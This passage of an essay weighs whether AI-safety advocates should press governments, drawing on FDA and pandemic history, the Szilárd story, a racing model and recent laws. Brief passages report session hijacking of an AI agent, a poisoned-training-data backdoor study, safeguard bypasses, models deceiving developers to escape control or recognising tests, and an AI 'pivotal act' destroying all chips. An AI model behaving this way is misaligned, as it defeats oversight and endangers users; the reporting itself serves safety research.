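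In *Testing, Testing, Hopefully*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the FDA of also blocking rapid home tests through shifting requirements and delay. He recalled that it had earlier resisted HIV and genetic tests for fear of what people might do with a positive result. The post includes the slogan "FDA Delenda Est", echoing the Roman senator Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage, but immediately adds that many other countries had done badly too. Alexander was sympathetic to such demands, but argued in *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"* that a slogan doesn't amount to a plan.

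These complaints also came from outside libertarian blogs. *Rapid COVID Tests* (2020), an event announcement on the Harvard Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics' website, said that federal regulators' failures over testing had contributed to the spread of the virus and to lockdowns. *U.S. Bureaucrats Are An Impediment To Pandemic Recovery* (Pipes, 2021) cites an estimate by the Harvard epidemiologist Michael Mina that rapid tests would have saved more than 100,000 American lives between June and December 2020. Pipes writes for a free-market think tank, and any such estimate depends on guesses about how many people would have stayed at home after a positive result. Testing is still probably the strongest part of the case against the FDA.

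Vaccines are a more mixed example. Moderna had designed its vaccine by 13 January 2020 and injected the first volunteer in March, but Americans could not get it until December. Some critics wanted human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the virus instead of waiting for them to be infected naturally. American regulators did not adopt this approach, and Britain approved a small challenge study only in February 2021, after mass vaccination had begun. It's not clear how much time challenge trials would have saved, because researchers first had to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and tests on healthy young volunteers reveal little about how well a vaccine protects old people.

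On the other hand, a vaccine within a year was extraordinarily fast, partly because of the American government. Through Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, it paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials had finished, so that the doses would be ready if the vaccines worked. The FDA then authorised the vaccines under emergency rules. Alexander thought it would not have done so without heavy political pressure, but this suggests that such pressure can improve a regulator, which is an argument for advocacy. In an earlier example of such pressure, AIDS activists protested at the FDA in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs, and in 1992 the agency began approving some drugs on early laboratory measures of benefit. Alexander credited the agency's faster reviews with probably averting about a hundred thousand deaths.

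Lockdowns are the other main evidence that governments can act. In March 2020, many closed schools, shops and borders within weeks. People still disagree about whether this was wise, and Krakovna and others thought it came too late. But anyone who had assumed that rich countries would never accept a huge economic loss to reduce a risk to life had to reconsider.

### From the pandemic to AI

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic with a slow takeoff, meaning the gradual arrival of advanced AI, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people found this reassuring because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice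 warning signs and agree that there was a problem.

Krakovna argued that governments had the same advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but its lessons didn't transfer well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or prepare to test. In March 2020, many people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. She expected people who called for early action on AI to look panicky too. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

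In the comments on her post, Krakovna called the pandemic only a minor update to her view of AI risk. In a later review she added more failures, such as travel bans that countries imposed when the Omicron variant was already spreading inside them. But she also noted that governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and she took some hope from this because it suggested that institutions can improve with practice.

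In the same discussion, another safety researcher objected that most institutions took about two months to act, a delay that is disastrous in an epidemic but might be fine for a problem that develops over years. Governments might also stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system, though they can't stop a new virus from appearing. Another participant was more pessimistic than Krakovna, expecting AI risk to become a partisan issue and dangerous systems to find human allies who would obstruct any response.

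In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) drew a much harsher lesson. He had told effective altruists in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI, and thought they had since achieved almost nothing. His test case was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Such research may have caused the pandemic, it has no large industry behind it, and governments often fund it. Soares argued that if governments would not ban it after a disaster that killed millions, they would not coordinate on AI, which is far more profitable and whose dangers are harder to explain. Yudkowsky used the same argument to challenge optimists about AI policy to win a ban on gain-of-function research first, then move on to the harder problem.

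The comparison with gain-of-function research counts against optimism about governments, but it is only one case, as a commenter on Soares's post pointed out. A government can do well on a hard problem and badly on an easier one. Other commenters cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the destruction of most chemical weapons and the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer as counterexamples. One recalled Anders Sandberg saying that his research on bans showed things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. That suggests AI would be hard to ban, since a lot of people want it. But it doesn't explain why gain-of-function research, which few people want, has been hard to ban.

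A better explanation may be that the agency overseeing much of this research in America had a stake in it. The National Institutes of Health also funded the research, and its experts had invested their careers in it. Advanced AI had no equivalent agency before 2023, and one defender of AI policy work argued that officials dealing with AI were asking what to do while the experts disagreed.

The record on gain-of-function research is also less bleak than it looked in 2022. The American government paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, although critics complained that some of the work carried on. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy. The suspension only limited funding, and it came more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak. It weakens the claim that governments never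 respond to a warning, but offers little reassurance to people who expect governments to have less than five years to respond to AI.

In a discussion of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of Soares's defenders agreed that marginal improvements in government might help and that unprecedented things do happen. He or she still advised putting less hope in them and preferring plans that would work even if governments behaved badly. This is a reason to keep doing technical research, but a much weaker reason to do no advocacy, since a plan can benefit from good laws without depending on them.

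### Stopping a technology and steering it

The FDA blocked Omegaven, a useful drug, for years, while the government allowed and paid for dangerous gain-of-function research on viruses that it perhaps should have stopped. Both cases fit the claim that governments are incompetent, but they are opposite failures, and someone deciding whether to campaign for AI rules needs to know which one to expect.

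The legal default probably explains much of the difference. A company must persuade the FDA before it sells a drug, so confusion, delay and cowardice all keep the drug off the market. Scientists did not need comparable approval for most virus research, so the same faults let the research continue. If this is right, an AI agency with the FDA's powers might well be too strict, while an agency that promotes AI and only monitors its dangers might be too lax.

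Under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", Grace argued that regulators' ignorance matters less if the goal is strict regulation. Rules made by people who don't understand a field slow down broad areas of activity every day, usually by accident. Similarly, a person can break a car without the understanding needed to make it run well. Many people whose opposition has held back genetic engineering could not explain how it works.

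Her best example is the FDA's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s until the 2000s. The bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Critics of the FDA see the ban as a scandal, but to somebody who thinks the next generation of AI might kill everyone, it is also evidence that a state can hold up a valuable technology for three decades. You can't consistently cite the FDA's power to delay things as a reason to think governments could never slow AI.

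But clumsy rules stop people who are conscientious or easily discouraged, while people who ignore the rules carry on. Alexander's worry that pressure mainly slows the careful companies therefore applies to badly made laws too. In his own medical work, Alexander has both broken such rules and been stopped by them. When a patient needed a European drug that was not available in America, he considered the official exemption process but instead showed the patient how to order the drug illegally online. On another occasion, he abandoned a study he thought was important because an ethics board put so many obstacles in his way.

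Drug approval can also favour companies that can pay for it. Alexander compared two brands of the same drug, doxepin. One company spent $100 million to have its version approved as a sleeping pill and charged about $250 a month, while an equivalent pill, approved only as an antidepressant, cost about $10. A costly AI licence might similarly protect the richest developers, who aren't necessarily the most careful. A badly designed rule might also burden hospital software but not the largest training runs, which would bring many of the drawbacks of slower AI and few of the benefits.

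Grace's argument is therefore strongest for crude measures that cover a whole field, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. Careless companies would have to obey an enforceable cap too, and officials wouldn't need to judge whether a particular model was safe. Her argument gives much less support to a law that requires officials to tell safe models from dangerous ones. The FDA's record is discouraging on that kind of task, and some people in AI safety added that researchers had no reliable technical standards to give a regulator. Grace claimed only that she tentatively expected that poorly aimed efforts would slow AI on net.

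### Government AI institutes

Before 2023, people could only guess whether a government would ever employ enough people who understood advanced AI to make such judgments. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

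Their testers have found problems the companies missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

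The British institute also does its own research. In October 2025 it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on poisoned training data, meaning documents planted to teach a model a hidden flaw. The researchers found that about 250 such documents were enough to create a simple flaw in models of very different sizes, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text. That December the institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

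The institutes' work is good evidence against the claim that governments cannot understand AI, but the evidence is limited because the work comes from small specialist teams in two countries, and companies gave them access voluntarily. It also doesn't address Alexander's complaint about the FDA, which was that its incentives caused delays, not that its scientists were ignorant. The institutes' staff have not faced those incentives, because they advise and test rather than license, and in 2025 neither institute could order a company to delay a release.

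## The claim that governments could not help until alignment was solved

Some sceptics thought that even an AI agency with excellent staff and sensible incentives would have had nothing useful to do. A safety law has to distinguish the systems it allows from the ones it forbids. Nobody could say which AI systems would stay safe as they became more powerful, because nobody knew how to build one that would. A legislature could either ban them all, which looked impossible, or legislate its best guess and put random obstacles in front of the people working on the problem.

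This view was already common in August 2017, when Zach Freitas-Groff, an effective altruist, asked whether AI safety needed public outreach. Freitas-Groff reported in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that most people in the field thought only research was useful for the time being, and that even talking to elites should wait. One reason they gave was that nobody knew how to program AI to be safe, so there was little to ask for. Freitas-Groff had doubts about this, because governments might still write rules for autonomous weapons or help the main developers coordinate, and the institutions governments built along the way could be useful later.

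Richard Ngo and Ben Pace disagreed about much the same question in 2018. Ngo wrote in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy* that he was optimistic about people going into AI policy and Pace was pessimistic. In October 2019 Pace claimed that nobody had policy advice that an American president could act on. The claim came up a few months later in an online question session with Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team.

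### When a law would help

The fullest version of the argument comes from a LessWrong discussion soon after CSET opened in 2019. A self-described sceptic who was new to AI policy asked what to read about it. Another member, who defended policy work, suggested that governments could pay for safety research or build aligned AI themselves. They could also forbid companies to deploy any system above a certain amount of computing power without a thorough review of whether it might work against humanity, and set up a board of investigators to evaluate every powerful system once a year.

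The defender didn't want a government to start on any particular plan yet, but expected good plans to appear as research progressed. So the two agreed about the present but disagreed about whether governments would ever have much to contribute.

The sceptic's main argument was that in a field where the experts disagree about which research is promising, even an intelligent official has nobody to defer to. The sceptic also had a low opinion of governments, and doubted that they could even work out which electric car batteries were worth investing in, but the argument doesn't depend on this. The sceptic made an exception for DARPA and IARPA, the American agencies that fund speculative research for the military and the intelligence services, because they start many projects and drop most of them, but even they would need a clear target.

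The sceptic could imagine ordinary policy having a major effect only if three things were true at once:

- Many developers approach advanced AI at about the same time, and no single team leaps ahead.
- Researchers have methods that make an AI try to do what its operator wants, and everybody knows that these methods work.
- The safe methods cost more than methods that cut corners but still give operators what they want in the short term.

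In such a world, each developer is tempted to save money and leave the danger to everyone else. The extra cost of making an AI aligned is called the alignment tax. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano distinguished getting people to pay this tax from doing research to reduce it. A government could make everyone pay by taxing or outlawing unaligned AI, as it might pollution. The sceptic added that the rule would have to be global, because anyone who ignored it would gain a lot from cheaper AI.

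If one team leapt ahead, officials would have to supervise people who understood the technology better than anybody else in the world. The sceptic didn't expect a law to help a team that knew or cared nothing about alignment, and didn't want a careful team to waste effort working around legal rules. The state might take over the project and run it like the Manhattan Project, but then only the technical team and a few military and political leaders would have any influence.

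If nobody knows how to build AI safely, officials cannot write a law that allows only safe AI. They could ban all AI, or any AI above some level of computing power, but the sceptic called this "a non-starter". And if safe AI costs no more than unsafe AI, developers will presumably choose it without a law.

The sceptic also described an extreme case in which governments would matter a great deal. A global coalition would build safe AI together, make it illegal for anyone else to build advanced AI, and monitor all the world's computing power to catch cheats. The sceptic thought this "maybe good, if totally implausible", and so in effect conceded that states could help before anyone solved alignment, if they were willing to do something drastic.

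The sceptic was 60 to 75% convinced by all this, and warned that it came from intuition and might be stupid. That leaves a lot of doubt about an argument that would dismiss the most powerful institutions in the world, and the defender made roughly this point. The sceptic also named grounds for a change of mind, including clear standards for aligned AI, more competent governments, companies more reckless than expected, and a well-coordinated effort by effective altruists to go into government and make its interference "smaller and saner".

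### The defender's replies

The defender answered the worry about research funding by pointing out that governments can ask experts to choose the projects. This would probably work better than the existing system, in which researchers without Open Philanthropy funding got money by persuading random donors. A government could also afford to build an aligned system that was too expensive to compete commercially. It might want a say in who could buy a superintelligent AI, even one that did exactly what its owner wanted.

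The defender also thought it should be much easier to tell whether a system is safe than to make an arbitrary system safe. This is true of many machines; an inspector can crash-test a car without knowing how to design one. But AI tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model helps a tester make a weapon, the tester knows it is dangerous. If it behaves well, it may be safe, but the tester may also have missed the problem, or the model may have recognised the test. A cautious regulator could still use such tests to stop systems that fail, but couldn't promise that the others were safe, so the reply answers only part of the objection.

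The defender's best reply was to ask why humanity wouldn't ban AI above some level of computing power if it were justifiably 90% confident that any such system would kill everyone. Each country gains by burning coal while others stop, but not by building a machine that kills its own people. The defender thought a ban might work even if nobody knew where the dangerous level lay. Most people would have to stop, while a few researchers looked for that level very carefully.

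A simple game from Grace helps show how much confidence a ban would need. Two players decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit. If either builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. Grace found that when the chance of disaster is 50%, each player does best by copying the other.

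With her payoffs and other probabilities, each player's best choice depends on the chance of disaster. Below 45%, each should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45 and 90%, each should hold back if the other does. Above 90%, each should hold back even if the other builds. The numbers are invented, and extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. But the example suggests that a ban doesn't always require near-certainty of disaster. In the middle range, it requires players to trust each other to comply, and inspections can help provide that trust.

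A ban would still require people to be convinced of the danger, and the sceptic's argument gives no reason to think they couldn't be. Advocates would have to explain the danger to voters and officials. If a ban is impossible only because too few people are worried, that is a poor reason not to warn more people.

There may also never be a clear moment when everyone recognises that alignment has been solved, which is what the sceptic wanted governments to wait for. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, expected an ambiguous situation in which researchers have some promising methods but can't be confident that they work. Society would then have to gamble on deploying superhuman AI or find a way to block it. A government that had waited for the experts to agree would be unprepared for that choice.

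Some people eventually drew the opposite conclusion from the same pessimism about alignment. Michael Dickens thought there was a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers wouldn't solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrived. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he therefore preferred donating to policy work over alignment research, and was most hopeful about campaigns for regulation to pause or slow AI. It makes little sense to delay government action until alignment is solved if you think solving it is nearly hopeless.

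### Delay and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky had a related reason for putting research before politics. In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, he divided plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian plan needs most of a legislature or most countries, and a unanimous plan fails if even a few people refuse. He thought speeding up a good technology was usually a local task. Slowing down a dangerous one was a hard majoritarian task, and stopping it altogether tended to need unanimity, which he considered impossible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

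The chapter did describe a possible law, which would make researchers publish their plans for keeping AI friendly or penalise those whose systems did damage. Such a law might be enough if somebody knew how to build a safe AI, the first AI couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of safe systems could protect people from a few unsafe ones. Yudkowsky wasn't willing to count on this, because he thought a system that improved itself might become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.

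By 2022 Yudkowsky's position was bleaker. In passages that Grace quotes from *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because graphics chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. He wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back, he thought, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. In another post that year, he guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic gave up, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later.

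Even if this is right, postponing the deadline could help a lot. Yudkowsky named the deadline as one of the two things that made alignment so hard, along with the need to succeed on the first critical try. Grace pointed out that a one-year delay gives eight billion people an extra year each, and only a tiny part of that time has to go into something useful. Governments change, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also thought that regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer than a year or two, and that people who worried about AI tended to dismiss any delay that wasn't permanent.

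The value of a delay does depend on how people use it. If companies keep improving their chips and algorithms in secret while safety researchers make no progress, the world may be no better off at the end. But that is a reason to use a delay well, and Grace's critics would need a further argument to show that delay in general is useless.

Yudkowsky hoped instead for a pivotal act, in which the builders of the first powerful AGI use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains the reasoning. Even if the first AGI shares human values, other people will soon be able to build AGIs that don't. Humans might not be able to coordinate well enough to prevent this, but a very intelligent machine perhaps could. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics chips, though he didn't recommend that particular act.

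A pivotal act would impose much the same worldwide prohibition as the sceptic's global coalition, but a private company could impose it without anybody's consent. The plan also accepts risks that no regulator could approve. Yudkowsky wrote that he would take an AGI that completed a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense if the alternative is near-certain extinction, but a government that put the risk of extinction at 5% would see the plan as a strong reason to shut the laboratory down by force.

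Critch had already objected to such plans in April 2022, in an essay on the negative consequences of intending a pivotal act. He argued that a company planning to shut down everyone else by force gives them a reason to distrust it, which makes a race more likely and cooperation on safety harder. He also thought it mattered who controlled the world's hardware, and that a state acting with public consent was very different from a company acting alone. He added that a company on its way to AGI would probably develop other alarming abilities first, which it could show to influential outsiders who might then help regulate the technology.

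Critch's objections are persuasive about the years before AGI, when a company's plans affect how other people behave. They are less persuasive about the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, in which AGI arrives and governments still haven't acted. But people who expect governments to fail, and so never ask them for anything, make that situation more likely.

### Rules that avoid the missing standard

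In February 2023 Karnofsky wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that he was still nervous about most ways governments might get involved, but thought they could be crucial later in setting standards and monitoring AI. That spring other people published policy proposals. Muehlhauser recalled in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* how hard it had been two years earlier to find goals that would clearly help. Several of the ideas he now proposed, such as tracking advanced chips and reporting accidents, don't require anybody to certify a model as safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* recommended outside audits, limits on access to computing power, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm.

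Another proposal from April 2023, listed in LessWrong's *AI Governance* index, was to make companies prove their models safe instead of making auditors prove them dangerous. There would still be no standard for proving safety, but the lack of one would now hold back companies instead of auditors. If nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, no company gets permission, and the rule is in effect a ban.

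Governments passed milder laws, and did so without waiting for alignment to be solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that today's models gain a good understanding of human values from their training text, but that the problem remains open. Legislators avoided the problem by writing rules about things that officials can check.

The amount of computation used in training is the easiest thing to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

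Computing thresholds work only because advanced AI turned out to need enormous data centres, which people did not always expect. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* describes a 2010 argument by the law professor John McGinnis that people could do AGI research in a garage, where inspectors would struggle to find it. McGinnis wanted governments to fund safe AI projects rather than regulate AI. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer argued in 2015 that regulating AI might be feasible because large companies and governments were doing more of the work. Scherer was closer to the truth, at least for the most capable models.

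But officials can't tell how dangerous a system is from the amount of computation, which only measures size. The Californian threshold is ten times the European one, and no theory of alignment establishes which is right. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous systems unless officials update it. Yudkowsky's point about better algorithms therefore applies to a threshold as much as to a voluntary pause.

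SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. This is close to the law Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Each company still chooses its own limits, so one that publishes weak limits and keeps to them may be obeying the law. Officials can punish a company for breaking its promises or lying about the risks without knowing which promises would be enough.

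Developers covered by the Californian law must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. An official can receive such a report without understanding why the model behaved that way, and a series of reports might eventually help researchers find out.

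These laws disprove the claim that a government without a standard for safe AI must either ban everything or obstruct people at random. Their demands are fairly predictable, and several leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Those earlier frameworks also make it unclear how much the laws have changed what companies do. None of the laws certifies that a powerful AI is safe, and the sceptic was right that governments didn't know how to do that.

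Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think governments can make good use of this period of ignorance. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now, but build strong agencies, give them flexible powers, and make sure they can get information from companies. Officials will then be able to write stricter rules competently if these become clearly necessary. The plan depends on having enough time to act between the first clear warning and the disaster. A 15-day deadline for incident reports is reasonable if the danger grows over several years, but it would help little if one company's system got out of control within a week.

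## The fear that warning governments would start a race between states

Some people in AI safety feared that a government that understood AGI would want to build it first. Those who instead doubted that regulators were competent, or that they had any standard to enforce, mostly assumed that such a government would want to make AGI safer.

They imagined that a campaigner might convince a defence minister that machines may soon outthink people. The minister would remember the machines' power better than their danger, and would fund a national project. A rival government would find out and fund one too, and both projects would neglect safety to avoid coming second. If they were right, a campaign that won governments' attention could do far more damage than one that everybody ignored.

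Siméon Campos (2022) explained in *AGI Timelines in Governance* why warning governments about AI might draw them into a race. It is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, and defence establishments have a worrying record of not caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous. Campos suggested that people who expected AGI before 2030 should avoid publicising the risk, in case governments entered the race sooner than they otherwise would. People who expected it later had less reason to keep quiet, because governments would have noticed by then anyway. Campos gave only a 60% chance that avoiding publicity mattered more if AGI was coming soon. The advice was also meant only for a period when governments knew little about AGI. That period was nearly over when Campos published it, because ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks earlier.

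In 2017 Dewey had already talked about development races, or even pre-emptive conflict, breaking out once governments and companies noticed how much influence AI might shift between them. The same year, Carrick Flynn remarked in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

Still, each step in the story could fail. The minister might be more impressed by the danger than by the power, or dismiss both as science fiction. The rival might decide the project was a waste of money.

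### Drawing attention to a weapon

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave people in AI safety a vocabulary for this fear. It defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A hydrogen bomb blueprint is hazardous because of its details, but even the bare idea of getting an explosion from fission is hazardous, since a capable team can work out the details.

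An attention hazard can exist even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to consider, and a loud debate about the most frightening ones shortens the search. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that further discussion of a published idea must be harmless.

Al-Qaeda's leaders described how an enemy's warnings drew them to chemical and biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern. They started a programme the next month, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*. With a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, the programme didn't achieve much, but a large state that became interested in AGI would have a lot more money.

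AGI is an unusual attention hazard, though. A terrorist wants anthrax because it is dangerous to other people, but AGI, as safety researchers describe it, is also dangerous to whoever builds it. A government that believed the whole warning would have little reason to want AGI. The hazard comes from a government that believes AGI would be powerful but not that it would endanger its builder.

Bostrom didn't conclude that people should say nothing, and he warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. His paper catalogues possible harms but doesn't estimate how common they are or whether the benefits of openness outweigh them. Someone who cites it against lobbying needs a separate argument that lobbying would do a lot of harm.

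### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd seemed to have faced the same choice. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. In early 1939, after German chemists had discovered fission, he tried to persuade other physicists to withhold their results. That August he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. America went on to build one, but Germany, the rival they feared, did not.

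Historical research by people in AI safety supports the view that the two scientists' warning did not bring about the weapon they feared, although the story told this way may suggest otherwise. MIRI commissioned a 72-page study of Szilárd from Grace and summarised it in *New report* (2015). Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium in response to the letter, but Grace found that the committee did not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

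*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), explains how the American bomb programme became a serious effort. By Ord's account, the programme spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources. Meanwhile, British scientists worked out how a uranium bomb could function and sent their report to Washington, where the head of the committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and the two of them pressed for a serious effort. America spent more than a hundred times as much in the programme's last three years as in its first three.

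A warning from the most famous scientist in the world got a president's support but only a weak committee. The large funding came after scientists had shown that the bomb could probably be built and advocates had pushed officials to read the evidence. This history is mildly reassuring about the risk that abstract warnings will start a race, but less so about demonstrations that a technology is feasible.

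Szilárd's attempt at secrecy worked for a while, and MIRI reported that it probably slowed the German project in expectation, though that project fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy mostly ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper. His team published in *Nature* in March and April 1939, and the second article showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards. According to MIRI, Joliot-Curie's publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

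Ord adds that once physicists knew about fission, Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. An idea that any competent person in the field can rediscover that quickly is very hard to keep secret. Szilárd at least had measurements worth hiding, because a bomb-maker needed them. Before 2023, the people in AI safety who thought about lobbying mostly had arguments, which they had already published in books and blog posts.

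Ord warned against using the history of the atomic bomb to predict how AI would develop, because AI isn't simply a weapon, several companies rather than rival national programmes might develop it, and the world of 2022 wasn't on the brink of total war.

### What rival teams know about each other

The last step in the feared chain of events is that competition makes people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this step mathematically.

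In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

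A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A larger *μ* means more safety, because capability then matters more to who wins and teams gain less by skimping on safety.

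Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and *μ* is 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The formulas give a chance of 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each team knows both.

Knowledge does harm in the model because a team that learns it is weak can win only by skimping on safety, and a leader that learns a rival is just behind has to skimp to stay ahead. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's strength, including its own. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, they are safer if they all know each other's strength than if each knows only its own.

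It is easy to put governments into this model. A state that starts its own project adds a team, and hostile states probably bring more enmity than companies do. With *μ* still at 2 and nobody knowing any capabilities, going from two bitter rivals to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. Halving the enmity between the five brings it down to 20%. (These numbers only illustrate the formulas, and nobody should treat them as forecasts.)

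But a government could also merge its country's competing companies into a single project. That would reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to do so. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a later LessWrong post, describes the same trade-off, in which government control could greatly reduce the spread of dangerous AGI but could also concentrate power in dangerous hands and make the remaining race more hostile. The model therefore gives reason to fear some kinds of government involvement and to hope for others.

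It also assumes that every team is already trying to build AI and that none can choose to stay out, so it doesn't cover a newly alarmed government's decision about whether to join the race.

### When it pays to build

Grace modelled that decision with the two-player game that gave the thresholds of 45% and 90% for a ban. She started with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs one unit and a player who ends up with more weapons takes ten units from the other. In a single round, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. She then made the weapon suicidal, so that if either player builds it, both lose everything, and a rival's project is no longer a reason to start one.

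The third version lies in between. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that each player loses ten units. Otherwise the players go back to the ordinary arms race. A player's average result in each situation is as follows:

- If you alone build, you pay 1, lose 10 with probability *p* and gain 10 with probability 1 − *p*. That comes to 9 − 20*p*.
- If both of you build, you pay 1 and lose 10 with probability *p*. Nobody takes anything from anybody, so the result is −1 − 10*p*.
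- If only your rival builds, you lose 10 either way, to the disaster or to the rival.
- If neither builds, you both get 0.

If you expect your rival to hold back, building is worthwhile if 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If you expect your rival to build, building is still better if −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, which means *p* is below 0.9. Between those two thresholds, you do best by copying your rival.

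| Chance of disaster | You build alone | Both build | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | 0 |

In this game, a warning that convinces both governments that the chance of disaster is 50% rather than 10% turns a race that neither can avoid into one that both can avoid if they trust each other. But if officials hear only about AI's power, they may raise their estimate of the prize instead. If they decide that a sole builder would gain 30 units rather than 10, building against a rival who holds back is the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches about 72%. A campaigner who doubles the officials' estimate of the danger from 30% to 60%, but also triples their estimate of the prize, leaves them more eager to build than one who raises only their estimate of the danger.

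Disagreement between governments can also start a race. If your rival thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, it will build. If you think the chance is 60%, you then do best by building too, even though you would otherwise have stayed out. In the middle range, convincing one government is not enough, and it matters a lot whether the less worried one can be persuaded.

The model's payoffs are invented, and it leaves out a great deal. It has only two players and no companies. The players choose once, at the same moment, so they can't talk, inspect each other's laboratories or stop halfway. A player who builds can gain only by taking things from the other. Real AI also produces medicines and software that people will pay for, so the model makes building look less attractive than it is.

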